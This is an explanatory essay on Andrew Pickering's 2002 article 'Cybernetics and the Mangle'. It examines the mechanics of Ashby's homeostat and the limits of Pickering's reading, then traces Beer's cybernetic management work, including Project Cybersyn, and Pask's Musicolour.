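# Andrew Pickering's "Cybernetics and the Mangle: Ashby, Beer and Pask" (2002)

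## What does the article argue, and where did it come from?

*Cybernetics and the Mangle*, published in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in June 2002, is an article by the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering about the British cyberneticians W. Ross Ashby, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask. In an earlier book about physicists, Pickering had described the world as a place that keeps surprising the people who deal with it. In the article, he mainly argues that the three cyberneticians built machines and ran projects that behave as the world does in that description, and that scholars in his own field could learn from them how to put theory to practical use. This account is based on the article's abstract, passages that other writers quote from it and Pickering's later statements.

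Pickering's field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make science and technology and how both shape society. Cybernetics is the postwar science of feedback, control and adaptation in animals, machines and organisations. It got its name from a 1948 book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. The usual example is a thermostat, which responds to the room temperature by switching the heating on or off, and so changes that temperature. Ashby, Beer and Pask took cybernetics well beyond thermostats. Ashby was a research psychiatrist who built a model of the brain in his spare time, Beer was a manager and consultant, and Pask made interactive machines for the arts and theatre. In the abstract, Pickering promises to discuss their "strange and fascinating devices" and the projects the devices served, some of them political or spiritual. He writes on the opening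 page that cybernetics has "a seductive mystery or glamour", a remark that Lettkemann and Meister (2003) quote in *Vom Flugabwehrgeschütz zum niedlichen Roboter*, their study of the field's appeal across disciplines.

### The mangle

The word "mangle" in the title comes from Pickering's book *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). A mangle is an old-fashioned laundry wringer, and Pickering borrowed the word for the open-ended process in which scientists, machines and ideas change one another during research. One of his main examples is a series of experiments to find free quarks.

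Quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, carry charges of one third or two thirds of the electron's. The charge on ordinary matter is a whole multiple of the electron's, so a single stray quark in a sample would leave it with a fractional charge. To look for such a charge, the physicists levitated tiny samples in a magnetic field, first grains of graphite and later small steel cylinders, and applied an electric field from the side with a pair of metal plates. The sideways force on a sample equals its charge multiplied by the strength of the electric field, so the physicists could calculate its charge from its movement. A value involving a third of the electron's charge would count as evidence of a free quark.

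The samples repeatedly moved in ways that the physicists' theory of their instrument did not allow for. The physicists eventually revised the theory, but they mainly responded by altering the apparatus and seeing what it did next. Early on, they moved the plates further apart, although theory favoured having them as close together as possible, and they began to get results they could believe. More surprises followed, and they made more adjustments. Several times the apparatus became reliable enough for them to publish results, and they reported finding no free quarks.

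Pickering calls the samples' unexpected movement a resistance and the shifting of the plates an accommodation. Both words have a narrower sense than in ordinary speech. Kristian Hvidtfelt Nielsen of the Steno Institute in Aarhus interviewed him before a seminar audience in April 2003, and the transcript appeared in one volume with Pickering's essay on Beer, *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006). In the interview, Pickering explains that "a resistance is to some kind of project". A grain of graphite drifting sideways is a resistance only to someone trying to measure its charge. An accommodation is any change that gets the project moving again, such as new plates, a new theory of the instrument, or even a different goal.

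The dance of agency is the alternation between the physicists and their apparatus. The physicists set up the magnet and plates, stand back while the apparatus acts, then take their turn again. By "agency" Pickering means only doing something, so graphite can have agency without having intentions. He argues that nobody could have worked out the successful gap between the plates beforehand, from theory or from the physicists' wishes, and that by the end the apparatus, the theory of it and the physicists' skills had all changed together.

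Pickering came to this view after trying and failing to apply the Strong Programme to particle physics. He took a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, left the subject in the mid-1970s and eventually joined the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh. The sociologists there were developing the Strong Programme, which explains what scientists believe by social causes, whether or not the belief is true. In one version the causes are group interests. Donald MacKenzie, for instance, traced rival statistical methods in Britain to the interests of different social groups. Pickering told Nielsen that he looked for something similar in particle physics and "couldn't see any of that kind of thing going on". Technique divided the two sides of a controversy, since each side used the methods it was expert in. Expertise could still have counted as a social explanation, but it kept developing as the physicists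 worked, and he could find nothing social that stayed fixed for long enough to explain the rest.

### A talk in search of a point

The article grew out of talks that Pickering gave as entertainment. In a 2025 talk, *Pickering's Cybernetics*, he recalled that in the late 1990s he "somehow got the idea" that cybernetics was a radically different sort of science from physics. He found reading about it frustrating. He soon tired of thermostats and steam-engine governors and didn't enjoy Wiener's books, but the writings of Ashby, Beer, Pask and a few others drew him in. He told Nielsen that whenever somebody invited him to speak about his work, he talked about his three cyberneticians and how amusing and imaginative they were. At the end of the first talk, he admitted to the audience that he did not know why he was talking about them.

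Pickering gave several versions of the talk. Before the last, at Virginia Tech, he decided to work out what made the subject interesting, and he found the answer in Ashby's homeostat. This was an electromechanical device, built in 1948, whose linked units changed their own wiring at random until they settled into a stable state. Pickering realised that it was "a little engineering model" of the picture of the world in his book *The Mangle of Practice*.

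Pickering says this conclusion struck him as pretty stupid, because he saw little reason to study people who were the same as him. So he asked how they differed from him. He had written a book, which was slightly comic because it used words to argue against treating words and theories as the most important part of science, whereas the cyberneticians had made the same view of the world "flesh". The published article is the final version of the talk, and this difference is its point.

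Pickering already had the idea of the mangle when he recognised it in the homeostat, and did not take it from the cyberneticians' writings. In 2025 he gave a similar account of the larger project that grew out of the article. He said he had looked for the common essence of these men's work, but there was none, and so "I made up my own story of what they had in common". He added that none of them even used the word "ontology".

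### From a knowable world to a surprising one

Most of the argument depends on the word "ontology", which means an account of what the world is made of and how it behaves, as distinct from epistemology, an account of how people come to know it. Pickering starts from the ontology of physics. Physicists, as Pickering (2010) described them in *Sketches of Another Future*, assume that the world has a definite structure, that people can know this structure, and that the job is to set it out in words and symbols. They treat the many things they do not know as territory still to be conquered. In the essay on Beer, Pickering's emblem for this view is the orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system whose gearing determines every future position of the planets.

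On Pickering's reading, cybernetics starts from what Beer in 1959 called "exceedingly complex systems", such as the brain, the firm and the economy, which Beer argued nobody can ever know completely. Pickering suggests that such a system may be too complex to understand in full, or may keep changing, so that knowledge of it goes out of date. He concedes that a science of the unknowable sounds like a contradiction, but he thinks Beer meant a science of getting along with these systems, a practical aim that people can achieve or fail to achieve without a complete theory.

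The aim calls for a different kind of device, and here Pickering contrasts the representational with the performative. A representational system works by building up a picture or model of the world. A firm's sales database is one: staff can go on filling it for years whether or not anyone acts on what is in it. A performative system works by acting and reacting, and its users need not care exactly what information flows through it so long as the organisation keeps adjusting to its surroundings. The contrast has a lot to do with time. Records describe the past, and no quantity of them prepares a firm for something truly new. Most enterprises, Beer complained in 1972, are steered "with the driver's eyes fixed on the rear-view mirror". (Pickering has no quarrel with representation as such. He told Nielsen that he wanted to rebalance the account of science, so that theories and models appear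 as part of getting things done.)

The mangle belongs on the cybernetic side of this divide. It describes, in words, a world that people can explore and adjust to but never fully know. Yet Pickering had found it in physics, whose practitioners believe the opposite, and this is what makes cybernetics special for him. As he put it in 2010, "I had to read physics against the grain" to arrive at the mangle. The physicists searching for quarks went through repeated surprises and adjustments, but only as a way to establish a fixed fact about electric charge. In his interview with Nielsen, Pickering distinguished two meanings of "ontology", how the world is and how people imagine it to be. He argued that physicists live in the same unpredictable world as everybody else but work in a way that hides that unpredictability.

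Pickering later illustrated this point in *New Ontologies*, a 2008 chapter that retells the journalist John McPhee's history of the attempts to control the Mississippi. Until 1928 the engineers followed a policy of "levees only", supported by the best hydrology of the day. They expected that closing off the river's outlets would make the water run faster, dig into its bed and sink to a lower level. Instead the river rose, the engineers raised the levees, and the river rose again. Cargo ships now pass above the streets of New Orleans. The engineers' theory treated the river as having constant properties, while in practice they were caught up in a dance of agency that nobody had planned. Pickering calls science in this role a "veil", because the timeless theory draws attention away from this back-and-forth. That is a much stronger claim than the quark example supports on its own. In the quark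 searches, the theory of the instrument was sometimes wrong and the physicists corrected it, which many of them would call ordinary science.

Pickering thinks cybernetic machines openly go through the process that he had to work to uncover in the history of physics. The homeostat, for example, meets a disturbance, changes itself, and changes again if that does not work. This parallel was certainly part of the 2002 argument, since a note in the essay on Beer refers readers to the article for the "affinity" between the cybernetic ontology and his own. According to a student's online reading notes, headed *Pickering*, page 430 of the article describes classical science as "an epistemological project" and cybernetics as "an ontological project" aimed at displaying and exploring the liveliness of the world. Student notes are weak evidence for the exact wording, but the contrast is Pickering's.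 He again proposes an ontological rather than an epistemological understanding of cybernetics in the abstract of *Ontological Theatre*, his 2007 essay on Pask.

### Theory that becomes something else

The article concludes that if Ashby could build a machine that behaves like the mangle, then theory in STS "need not rest at the level of theory", a passage Nielsen read out to Pickering. Pickering had learned from Ashby's homeostat that there could be a "mangleish style of engineering", very different from the classical kind. Beer and Pask had shown him that the same could hold for management, the arts, politics and spirituality. In 2003 he still named this as the part that excited him most.

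The proposal is unusual for someone in STS. As Pickering explained in 2010, scholars in the field normally keep their distance from the science they study. They do not use physics to explain the history of physics, and under the Strong Programme they are supposed not to care whether the science is true. He had worked that way until about 2000, but with cybernetics he wanted to learn from his subject and even contribute to it. He said he had "gone native." Within a year of the article's publication, Lettkemann and Meister had observed that Pickering no longer treated cybernetics as an object of study for STS, but as a model for STS to follow.

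The three cases partly support the proposal, because they show that people who saw the world in roughly Pickering's way could build things and run projects on that basis. But Ashby built the homeostat 47 years before *The Mangle of Practice* came out, and he owed nothing to STS. The history of cybernetics therefore cannot show whether a scholar can start from STS theory and end up with a working machine or a better-run firm.

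The abstract offers the conclusion as a suggestion that the "antidisciplinary impulse" of science studies might find inspiration in the cyberneticians. "Antidisciplinary" implies distrust of the divisions between disciplines, whereas interdisciplinary work combines knowledge from several disciplines and leaves the divisions in place. The mangle gives some reason for this distrust. In the quark searches, the physicists' skills (a topic for sociology) and the behaviour of the apparatus (a topic for physics) changed in a single process, so a scholar who kept to either discipline would miss half of it. Beer also paid little attention to such boundaries. In the essay on him, Pickering follows one view of the world through Beer's work on factories, computers, government and yoga, and admires the way it "breaks down modern disciplinary distinctions".

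## How does Ashby's homeostat work, and does it fit Pickering's reading?

Anyone who wants to check Pickering's claim that the homeostat behaves like the mangle needs to know what its parts do, though he told the audience of his 2010 talk that its details "don't matter at all".

### From one unit to four

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes each unit as a box with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carries a wire, or needle, whose tip dips into a small trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough put a voltage across the water, so the voltage at the tip depends on where the needle points. An electronic valve turns that voltage into the unit's output, a current roughly proportional to the needle's distance from the centre. Currents from other units flow through coils around the magnet and turn it one way or the other. Each incoming current first passes through two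 controls, one for its direction and one for its strength.

Once the units are connected, these parts form a loop. When one needle moves, it changes its unit's output, which moves the other needles, and their units' outputs then push on the first needle. If this push opposes the original movement, the needle returns to the centre. If it adds to the movement, the needle swings away faster and faster, which Ashby called a runaway.

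The second half of the mechanism starts working when a needle strays about 45 degrees from the centre. The current is then strong enough to close a relay, which powers a stepping switch. The switch has 25 positions, each with its own components for setting the direction and strength of an incoming current. Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. A timing device lets the switch move only once every two or three seconds, so that each new setting has time to take effect. The switch keeps stepping until the needle comes back inside the limit and the relay opens.

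Ashby first demonstrated this with a single unit whose output fed back into itself. He reversed the connection by hand, so the current that had been correcting the needle now drove it outwards. The needle ran to its limit, the switch stepped once, and the needle came back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth kept the needle stable.

In the full machine, each of the four units receives current from the other three, so those three are its environment. The operator can call one unit the animal and the rest its environment, or divide them some other way, because the wiring is the same in either case.

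Ashby called the machine ultrastable, meaning that it can regain stability by changing its own internal settings when a key variable leaves its limits. He explained this using the example of an automatic pilot. An ordinary one keeps an aeroplane level as long as an engineer has connected it to the ailerons correctly. If it were connected in reverse, it would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trip its switches, which would keep stepping until the connection worked. Di Paolo's lecture slides, *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), describe this as double feedback, in which one loop runs between the organism and its surroundings and the other lets the organism's vital variables alter how it responds.

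Di Paolo also questions how a variable that is essential to life, such as body temperature, can leave its limits without killing the animal. Ashby partly answered this by putting the trigger well inside the fatal limit, just as pain usually starts well before an injury becomes fatal. He cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

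### How long the search takes

With 25 settings on each of four switches, the machine has 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The time it takes to settle depends on how many of them are stable. If one in 50 is stable and each trial is an independent draw, the machine needs 50 trials on average, or about two minutes. Treating the trials as independent is a simplification, since each switch goes through its positions in a fixed order. Under these assumptions, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, so about 13% of runs would still be unsettled after 100 trials.

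Trial and error can take far longer in larger machines. Suppose 20 parts must all succeed at the same moment, and each has a one-half chance on every trial. All 20 succeed together once in 2²⁰ trials on average, which is about a million trials, or a month at the homeostat's pace. But if each part can keep its success while the others go on trying, about half of the remaining parts succeed in each round, and six rounds are usually enough.

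Ashby made the same argument with a thousand variables, each having an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If they must all succeed together, the wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. He put it at eight minutes if they can succeed one after another, and at half a second if they can all try independently. Both of these shorter times are too low. His own formula gives 33 minutes for variables that succeed one after another, and the slowest of a thousand independent variables would take about 11 seconds. His conclusion still holds, because the corrected times are tiny compared with the wait for all of them to succeed together. Ashby compared the process to the growth of a crystal, which would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once instead of joining one at a time.

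Parts can keep their successes only if they do not affect one another, but the parts of a brain have to work together. Ashby described the two requirements, complexity and speed, as conflicting. The homeostat also failed to retain earlier adaptations. After adapting to a second environment, it had to start from scratch on returning to the first, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. Ashby was still working on this problem in 1956, when he asked in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* what must hold for adaptations to accumulate.

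### DAMS

As a solution, Ashby proposed a system whose parts connect and disconnect as it runs. He tried to build one, which he named DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". According to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a dissertation on the collapse of cybernetics, the crucial components were neon tubes, which conduct only above a certain threshold. A part that had adapted could then become inactive and keep its settings while the rest kept searching.

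Ashby could not find a satisfactory design for DAMS. He eventually decided that, by his own theory, he should not need one, and resolved to "join all at random, and trust". With only ten valves in place, he already found the machine "exceedingly difficult to understand". Malapi-Nelson writes that he watched it for two years and that it was "plainly chaotic" and never became stable by itself. That may be too strong. The index to Ashby's notes on the machine, ashby.info's *Other Index 4*, has entries on its resting states and on habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, though some of these may record calculations rather than observations. The index also shows that he was disappointed. DAMS grew to 100 valves, yet one entry describes it as too small to show the behaviour he had built it for. He neglected it from March 1953 to August 1956, and a late entry reads "DAMS was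 built by an ignoramus".

Ashby had some warning from his own mathematics. In the appendix to *Design for a Brain*, he tested sets of linear equations with random coefficients. With two variables, about one system in four is stable, and the chance appeared to fall as he added more. He concluded that one should assume a large system is unstable until it is shown to be stable. Yet in the preface to the same book he says that a system assembled largely at random has a fundamental tendency to arrange itself into stability. He was relying on the switching parts to find a stable arrangement, and in the homeostat they did. But switching only helps if it finds one in a reasonable time. Ashby later extended the claim, saying that all isolated systems whose present state fixes the next move towards equilibrium. An online notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, praises the book but calls this an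 overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander indefinitely.

Smaller successes came later. Di Paolo describes using simulated evolution to produce robots that steered towards light. Their artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity went too high or too low. When he swapped the left and right sensors, a robot lost its way, began to change, and eventually found the light again. But in 2006 he noted that there were "not many ultrastable robots around".

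### Counting states

Ashby's other main result, the law of requisite variety, applies to any regulator, however it finds its settings. By variety he meant the number of distinct states a system can take. The law limits how well a regulator with few responses can counter many disturbances. Ashby (1956) made it a centrepiece of his theory in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

When a disturbance arrives, the regulator responds, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. The law assumes that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to the outcome the regulator is meant to produce. With 50 disturbances and 25 responses, at most 25 disturbances can end there, so there must be at least two outcomes. In general, there are at least as many outcomes as the number of disturbances divided by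 the number of responses. This limit need not hold without the assumption. A roof keeps out rain, hail and snow with a single response, because all three have the same outcome for the people underneath.

In his 2006 essay on Beer, Pickering applies the law to the homeostat. He gives each unit a variety of 25 and says that a unit could stay stable when connected to another with the same number of states, but "might fail against one having twice that number". That could happen, but it doesn't follow from the law. A homeostat only has to keep its needle within a broad band, and two different outcomes could both lie inside that band. One setting can also cope with several environments. Ashby showed this by reversing one of the machine's connections from time to time, which in effect alternated two environments. The switch moved on from settings that suited only one of them and stopped at a setting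 that was stable in both. Nor would an equal number of states guarantee stability, because the law gives only the minimum variety a regulator needs, and all 25 settings might be wrong for the environment.

### Does the machine behave like the mangle?

Pickering starts from the fact that no unit contains a description of the others. In 2010 he wrote that none of the homeostats "ever knew anything about its environment". He sees their exchange of currents as a dance of agency, with the runaway as the resistance and the step of the switch as the accommodation.

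In the 2006 essay, Pickering calls the homeostat a "performative brain" and contrasts it with the reasoning brain of symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. A symbolic chess program, for example, holds a description of the board and works out the consequences of possible moves before making one. Faced with the reversed ailerons, such a program would need some representation of the aeroplane from which to infer that the connection was the wrong way round, whereas the homeostat would change connections until the rolling stopped.

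This account of the mechanism is accurate, but the homeostat is an incomplete likeness of the mangle, because in the mangle the goal can change too. The quark physicists could have decided to measure something else, whereas Ashby fixed the homeostat's limit at 45 degrees and its list of settings at 25 per switch. The homeostat also stops when it succeeds, while research goes on to new problems. Pickering himself called it "a device for staying the same", and Grey Walter, another British cybernetician, mocked it as *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine.

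Ashby's determinism looks like a more serious problem. He set out to show that a brain could be entirely mechanical and still adapt, and he relied on the principle that a determinate system, started twice from the same state, does the same thing both times. Malapi-Nelson recounts a conference in New York in March 1952 where the engineer Jerome Wiesner called the homeostat "randomly operated". Ashby objected at once that its behaviour depended "determinately" on whether its variables were within their limits. The random numbers were fixed in the wiring from the start. *Design for a Brain* explains more formally that anyone who tracks all four needles and all four switches sees a system with one permanent pattern of behaviour, and that the succession of failed patterns appears only to someone who watches the needles alone.

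So the homeostat is as deterministic as the orrery, the clockwork solar system that Pickering uses as its opposite. Pickering can accept this, since in the 2010 talk he praised cellular automata, grids of cells that follow very simple fixed rules, because some of them never stop producing surprises. The main difference between the two machines is that the maker of an orrery must know how the planets move before cutting the gears, while Ashby did not have to know what the homeostat would face. He deliberately tested the finished machine with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. The machine became unstable, the switches stepped, and it settled again. This is good evidence for Pickering's claim that the machine copes with the unknown.

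### Must a good regulator be a model?

In the second half of the fibre test, Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, and the machine became unstable again because its new settings worked only with the fibre in place. In his words, the settings "took notice of" the fibre. Something about the surroundings had therefore affected the settings inside the machine, and the hardest question for Pickering's reading is whether to call that effect a representation.

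In his late work, Ashby seems to have held that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. Roger Conant and Ashby (1970) published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of the System*. By a good regulator they meant one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than it has to be. They proved that such a regulator has one definite response to each state of the system.

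In a greenhouse, for example, the best response might be to heat on cold days, open the vents on hot ones and do nothing on mild ones. A controller that sometimes heated and sometimes opened the vents on equally cold days would make the temperature vary more. One that switched at random between two identical heaters would do no harm but would be needlessly complicated. A controller with neither fault does one thing for each kind of day, and Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between weather and action a model. The model can be very crude, since several kinds of weather may share a response, and the controller doesn't need a picture of the weather to consult before acting. The theorem also leaves open how a regulator comes to have the right responses.

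The theorem does not strictly cover the homeostat, whose switches stop at the first setting that keeps the needles within limits, which need not be the best one. But a settled homeostat meets each push on a needle with a definite opposing current, so it has a model in roughly the theorem's sense. That is compatible with Pickering's reading, because such a model is a pattern of action. The theorem does count against treating Ashby as an opponent of models, however, since Conant and Ashby concluded from it that a brain which regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. Ashby's idea of knowledge was practical, and one entry in the index to his DAMS notes reads "'Knowing' means controlling". By that standard a settled homeostat knows its surroundings, and Pickering's statement that the units never knew anything holds only for descriptive knowledge.

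Descriptive knowledge can help someone avoid a danger they have never encountered, which the homeostat cannot do. Ashby imagined connecting the machine to a powerful spring that would suddenly drag the magnets away if the needles passed through a particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because its switches respond only after a needle has gone too far. He pointed out that animals fail in the same way, which is why traps work. A person who has read a warning sign can avoid a trap without having stepped in one.

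Pickering does not deny that such knowledge is useful. He had told Nielsen that he wants theories and models to count as part of acting, though he did not say this in reply to Conant and Ashby. In an essay on agency that returns to the quark searches, Pickering (2023) calls scientists' knowledge "parasitic on action" but grants that scientists do not put their apparatus together at random. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because Ashby's arithmetic shows that blind trial soon becomes hopeless as the number of parts grows. The physicists could not have tried every possible arrangement of plates, magnets and samples. Their theories were sometimes wrong about what would work, but they reduced the number of things worth trying, and the homeostat has no way of doing this.

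## What did Beer and Pask make of the homeostat?

Ashby's homeostat regulated only its own needles. Stafford Beer wanted to put something like it in charge of a factory, and Gordon Pask built machines on a similar principle for musicians and gallery visitors. According to the student's notes headed *Pickering*, the 2002 article followed Beer's use of the homeostat in management and described two of Pask's machines, Musicolour and the Colloquy of Mobiles. But most of the detail about Beer comes from Pickering's later texts, especially the 2006 essay.

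### A brain for the factory

In the 1950s, when Beer worked for United Steel, people were imagining an "automatic factory" in which computers would control everything. Beer compared it to a dog with its nervous system cut below the brain. Such a dog keeps its reflexes but cannot learn, and the automatic factory would likewise go on efficiently making a product that nobody bought any more. Beer concluded that the factory needed a brain of Ashby's kind.

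Pickering takes the design from a 1960 paper by Beer. A "T-machine" collects figures about the factory and its surroundings and makes them usable. A "V-machine" turns decisions into instructions for buying, production and selling. The "U-machine" between them is a homeostat that looks for a balance between the firm's internal condition and its market. If orders fell while unsold steel piled up, the U-machine would try one change after another until both sides were back within tolerable limits.

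By 1960 Beer had a partial version running at Templeborough Rolling Mills, a subsidiary of United Steel. Every day, staff took figures such as tons of material bought, its cost and the cash at the bank, and reduced them to 12 variables, six describing the inside of the mill and six its economic environment. Pickering calls this a simulation of a cybernetic factory, because people stood in for the machines. Clerks did the T-machine's calculations, following rules from the firm's operational researchers, who applied mathematics to management. The U-machine, the part Beer had taken from Ashby, still did not exist, so managers made its decisions using the 12 variables.

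### Ponds and metal threads

Beer wanted a U-machine that could reorganise itself, as the homeostat did, with enough variety to cope with the firm's surroundings. Computers were very expensive, but his deeper objection to building the machine from components was that it would take a blueprint, and drawing one up "is just what we do not want to do". He decided to look for something in nature that already adapted and connect the factory to it. Dubberly and Pangaro (2015), in *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, quote Pickering's explanation that Beer thought "ecosystems are smarter than we are", meaning that by acting they can solve some problems that people cannot solve by thinking.

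Beer's 1962 progress report covers a strange range of candidates. He had used feedback to train young children to solve simultaneous equations without teaching them the mathematics, and he discussed doing something similar with mice. He tried to get water fleas from a local pond to swallow iron filings so that he could send them signals with magnetic fields. With *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, he tried light instead. Finally, he set up a tank containing a whole pond ecosystem, including a leech, and reported that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night".

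None of these ever ran a factory. In The Santiago Boys' July 2022 interview *Andy Pickering*, Pickering says that the water fleas excreted the iron and made a mess of the water. He adds that Beer and Pask did this work in their spare time. He thinks the research failed for practical reasons, not reasons of principle. In 2010 he described the problem as "getting ponds to care about us".

The joke points to a serious difficulty. A pond adjusts in ways that keep the pond going. For it to manage a steel mill, problems at the mill would have to disturb the pond, and the pond's recovery would also have to help the mill. Somebody would have to arrange those connections, and Pickering accepts in the interview that this required "a deep understanding" of both the factory and the pond. That is awkward because the project was an attempt to manage without such understanding. Ashby never faced this problem,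 because he wired the homeostat's units together himself and chose the limits at which they reacted.

Beer and Pask got further with metal threads, which grew between the electrodes of an electrochemical cell when they passed currents through it. The threads' paths depended on the voltages. By rewarding the growth they wanted, Beer and Pask trained a cell connected to a microphone to respond to different frequencies of sound. This "ear" is a good example of a machine acquiring a sense that its makers did not design. But Beer and Pask still decided what the cell should become sensitive to, because they supplied the reward.

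### The Viable System Model

Beer gave up on ponds in the early 1960s. In his 1972 book *Brain of the Firm*, he put human managers where he had once intended to put ponds, and concentrated on how information should flow between the managers. He based the resulting Viable System Model on the human nervous system and gave it five levels, which he called systems.

System One consists of the units that do the work, such as a company's subsidiaries. System Two stops them from interfering with one another. System Three uses mathematical models of production to keep track of them, and can move resources between them. System Four considers the organisation's environment and future, and has a simulation on which managers can try out major decisions. System Five is the most senior management. The pattern repeats at every scale, so each subsidiary should contain five systems of its own.

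Beer modelled the links between the levels on the homeostat. He wanted proposals to pass back and forth, with each side rejecting what it could not accept, until they found one that suited both. Pickering calls this "reciprocal vetoing". Suppose System Four proposes a new product and System Three finds that the plants cannot make it cheaply enough. System Three's refusal corresponds to a homeostat's needle reaching its limit, and System Four has to try something else.

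Beer had a good reason for wanting levels, which Pickering traces in the 2022 interview to Ashby's calculations of how long a large system takes to settle if everything in it interacts freely. In Beer's model the working units run themselves most of the time, much as the heart and lungs do, so each can solve most of its problems without waiting for all the others to solve theirs. This is a better argument for the model than its resemblance to the nervous system, since a firm could resemble a body in many ways without benefiting from it.

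The model is harder to fit into Pickering's contrast between acting on the world and representing it. Systems Three and Four both rely on predictive computer models, and Pickering admits that these are "significant representational elements". He answers that the programs at System Three discarded nearly all the information that reached them instead of storing it. He adds that Beer wanted managers to keep comparing the models' predictions with events and revising the models, so people would find out only through use whether a model was any good.

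The first answer doesn't help him much, because a program needs some picture of what is normal to decide what to discard. The second describes Beer's intentions fairly, but ordinary forecasters also correct their models when events contradict them. Beer added the demand that a model feed directly into decisions. His approach is therefore a particular way of using representations, quite unlike the homeostat, which made no predictions.

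### Chile

Beer got one chance to build the whole model from scratch. In July 1971 he received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Chile's state development corporation. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising the economy, and by the end of the year it had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Flores wanted to know how to manage them. Beer arrived in Chile in November, and the work became Project Cybersyn.

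*Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Eden Medina's 2011 history, describes the project's four parts. The first was a telex network that connected the factories to Santiago, where the project had the use of a single mainframe computer. The state telecommunications company already had 400 unused telex machines in storage. The second was Cyberstride, a program that examined production figures from the factories. When a figure looked unusual, Cyberstride estimated whether the change was temporary, the beginning of a trend or a lasting jump, and it revised its forecasts as more data came in. The third was CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy for testing long-term policies, and the fourth was an operations room where officials could look at the results and make decisions.

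In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the network's telex machines to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel, trucks and raw materials to where they were most needed. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

This may not count as a success for cybernetics. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), an online notebook page about Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the government coordinated its trucks without Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. The strike ended in a political compromise. The other parts of the system achieved less. Cyberstride worked, but its warnings arrived too late to be much use. Graphic designers drew the operations room's charts by hand, and the screens displayed them as slides. Shalizi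 found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting the simulator.

In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022), Raúl Espejo, one of the project's leaders, confirms the delay. He recalls that data and reports took a few days, which the team called "almost real time". He thinks critics of the technology miss the point, because Cybersyn's main contribution was the Viable System Model. After the military coup of September 1973 ended the project, he moved to Britain and developed a new version of the software for clients that included Hoechst and 3M, but they were more interested in help with understanding their own organisations. Espejo made his career in this work, so he is not a neutral judge, but his experience suggests that the model was useful for diagnosing problems.

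Pickering claims more than that. In the 2006 essay he says that Beer's applications of the model show that one can build systems that adapt to the unknown. The Chilean project cannot show this because, as he says himself, it never went into full operation.

### Who could veto whom?

Critics on both left and right, in Chile and abroad, called Cybersyn technocratic. The Chilean opposition described it as a new form of government surveillance. Beer was dismayed by the idea that he was building an instrument of command. Pickering reports that he answered that the levels could veto one another, so control ran in both directions. Beer wanted workers to design the models of their own factories, because they knew the factories best, and he helped to design controls for the operations room that did not require typing. In a lecture in February 1973 he said he was making "the maximum effort towards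 the devolution of power". He also imagined giving citizens dials to show how pleased or displeased they were, with the combined result displayed beside a politician speaking on television.

In 2010 Pickering said, "In a way, I think both sides were right." He likes Beer's version and wants people to remember it, but he concedes that the same flows of information could serve an authoritarian government. Beer regarded a factory's report of difficulties as a cry for help, but a harsh manager could treat it as a reason for punishment. In the 2006 essay Pickering adds that some factions in Chile hoped to use the system this way after the coup.

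The system as built supports the critics rather more than Pickering's even verdict does. To protect the factories, the design had Cyberstride warn a factory first and give it some time to fix the problem before anyone higher up heard of it. But Shalizi, citing Medina's book, reports that the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and Espejo at the same time. Engineers decided what to measure at each plant, with little involvement from the workers. Reports did go up to Santiago, but much of the bargaining between levels remained a plan. Pickering said in 2022 that, as far as he knew, nobody in Chile had fully put into practice the repeating structure, with a complete model inside each unit.

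Beer's answer has a further weakness that more time would not have fixed. A homeostat unit has to respond to its neighbours because their current physically turns its magnet, but a minister can ignore a factory. The veto therefore works only if the people at the top agree to be bound by it, which a diagram of information flows cannot ensure.

Beer later devised a procedure with no top level, which he called syntegration. It organizes a discussion on the plan of an icosahedron, a solid with 30 edges and 12 corners. Each edge stands for a participant and each corner for a topic, and each participant discusses the two topics at the ends of their edge. Five edges meet at every corner, so five people discuss each topic, and each of them carries ideas to a second group. After several rounds, a proposal can travel around the whole figure and return, changed, to the people who made it. Beer called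 this "perfect democracy". The procedure removes hierarchy from the discussion, but an employer who sponsors the event can still disregard the outcome.

### A machine that gets bored

Pask's machines had much less power over people. Musicolour, from the early 1950s, turned a musician's performance into a light show. Pask made its internal settings change during the performance, so the performer could not learn its responses once and for all. When the music became repetitive, the lights gradually stopped responding, and Pask said the machine got "bored". The performer then tried something new and the lights came back, until the new material became repetitive too.

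Ashby's DAMS notes describe the same habituation, but here it completes a loop. The music affects the lights, the lights affect what the performer plays next, and what the performer has already played affects how the machine responds. According to the student's notes, the 2002 article quotes Pask as saying that the performer "trained the machine, and it played a game with him". Pask thought of the system as an extension of the performer, who could use it to achieve effects he could not achieve alone.

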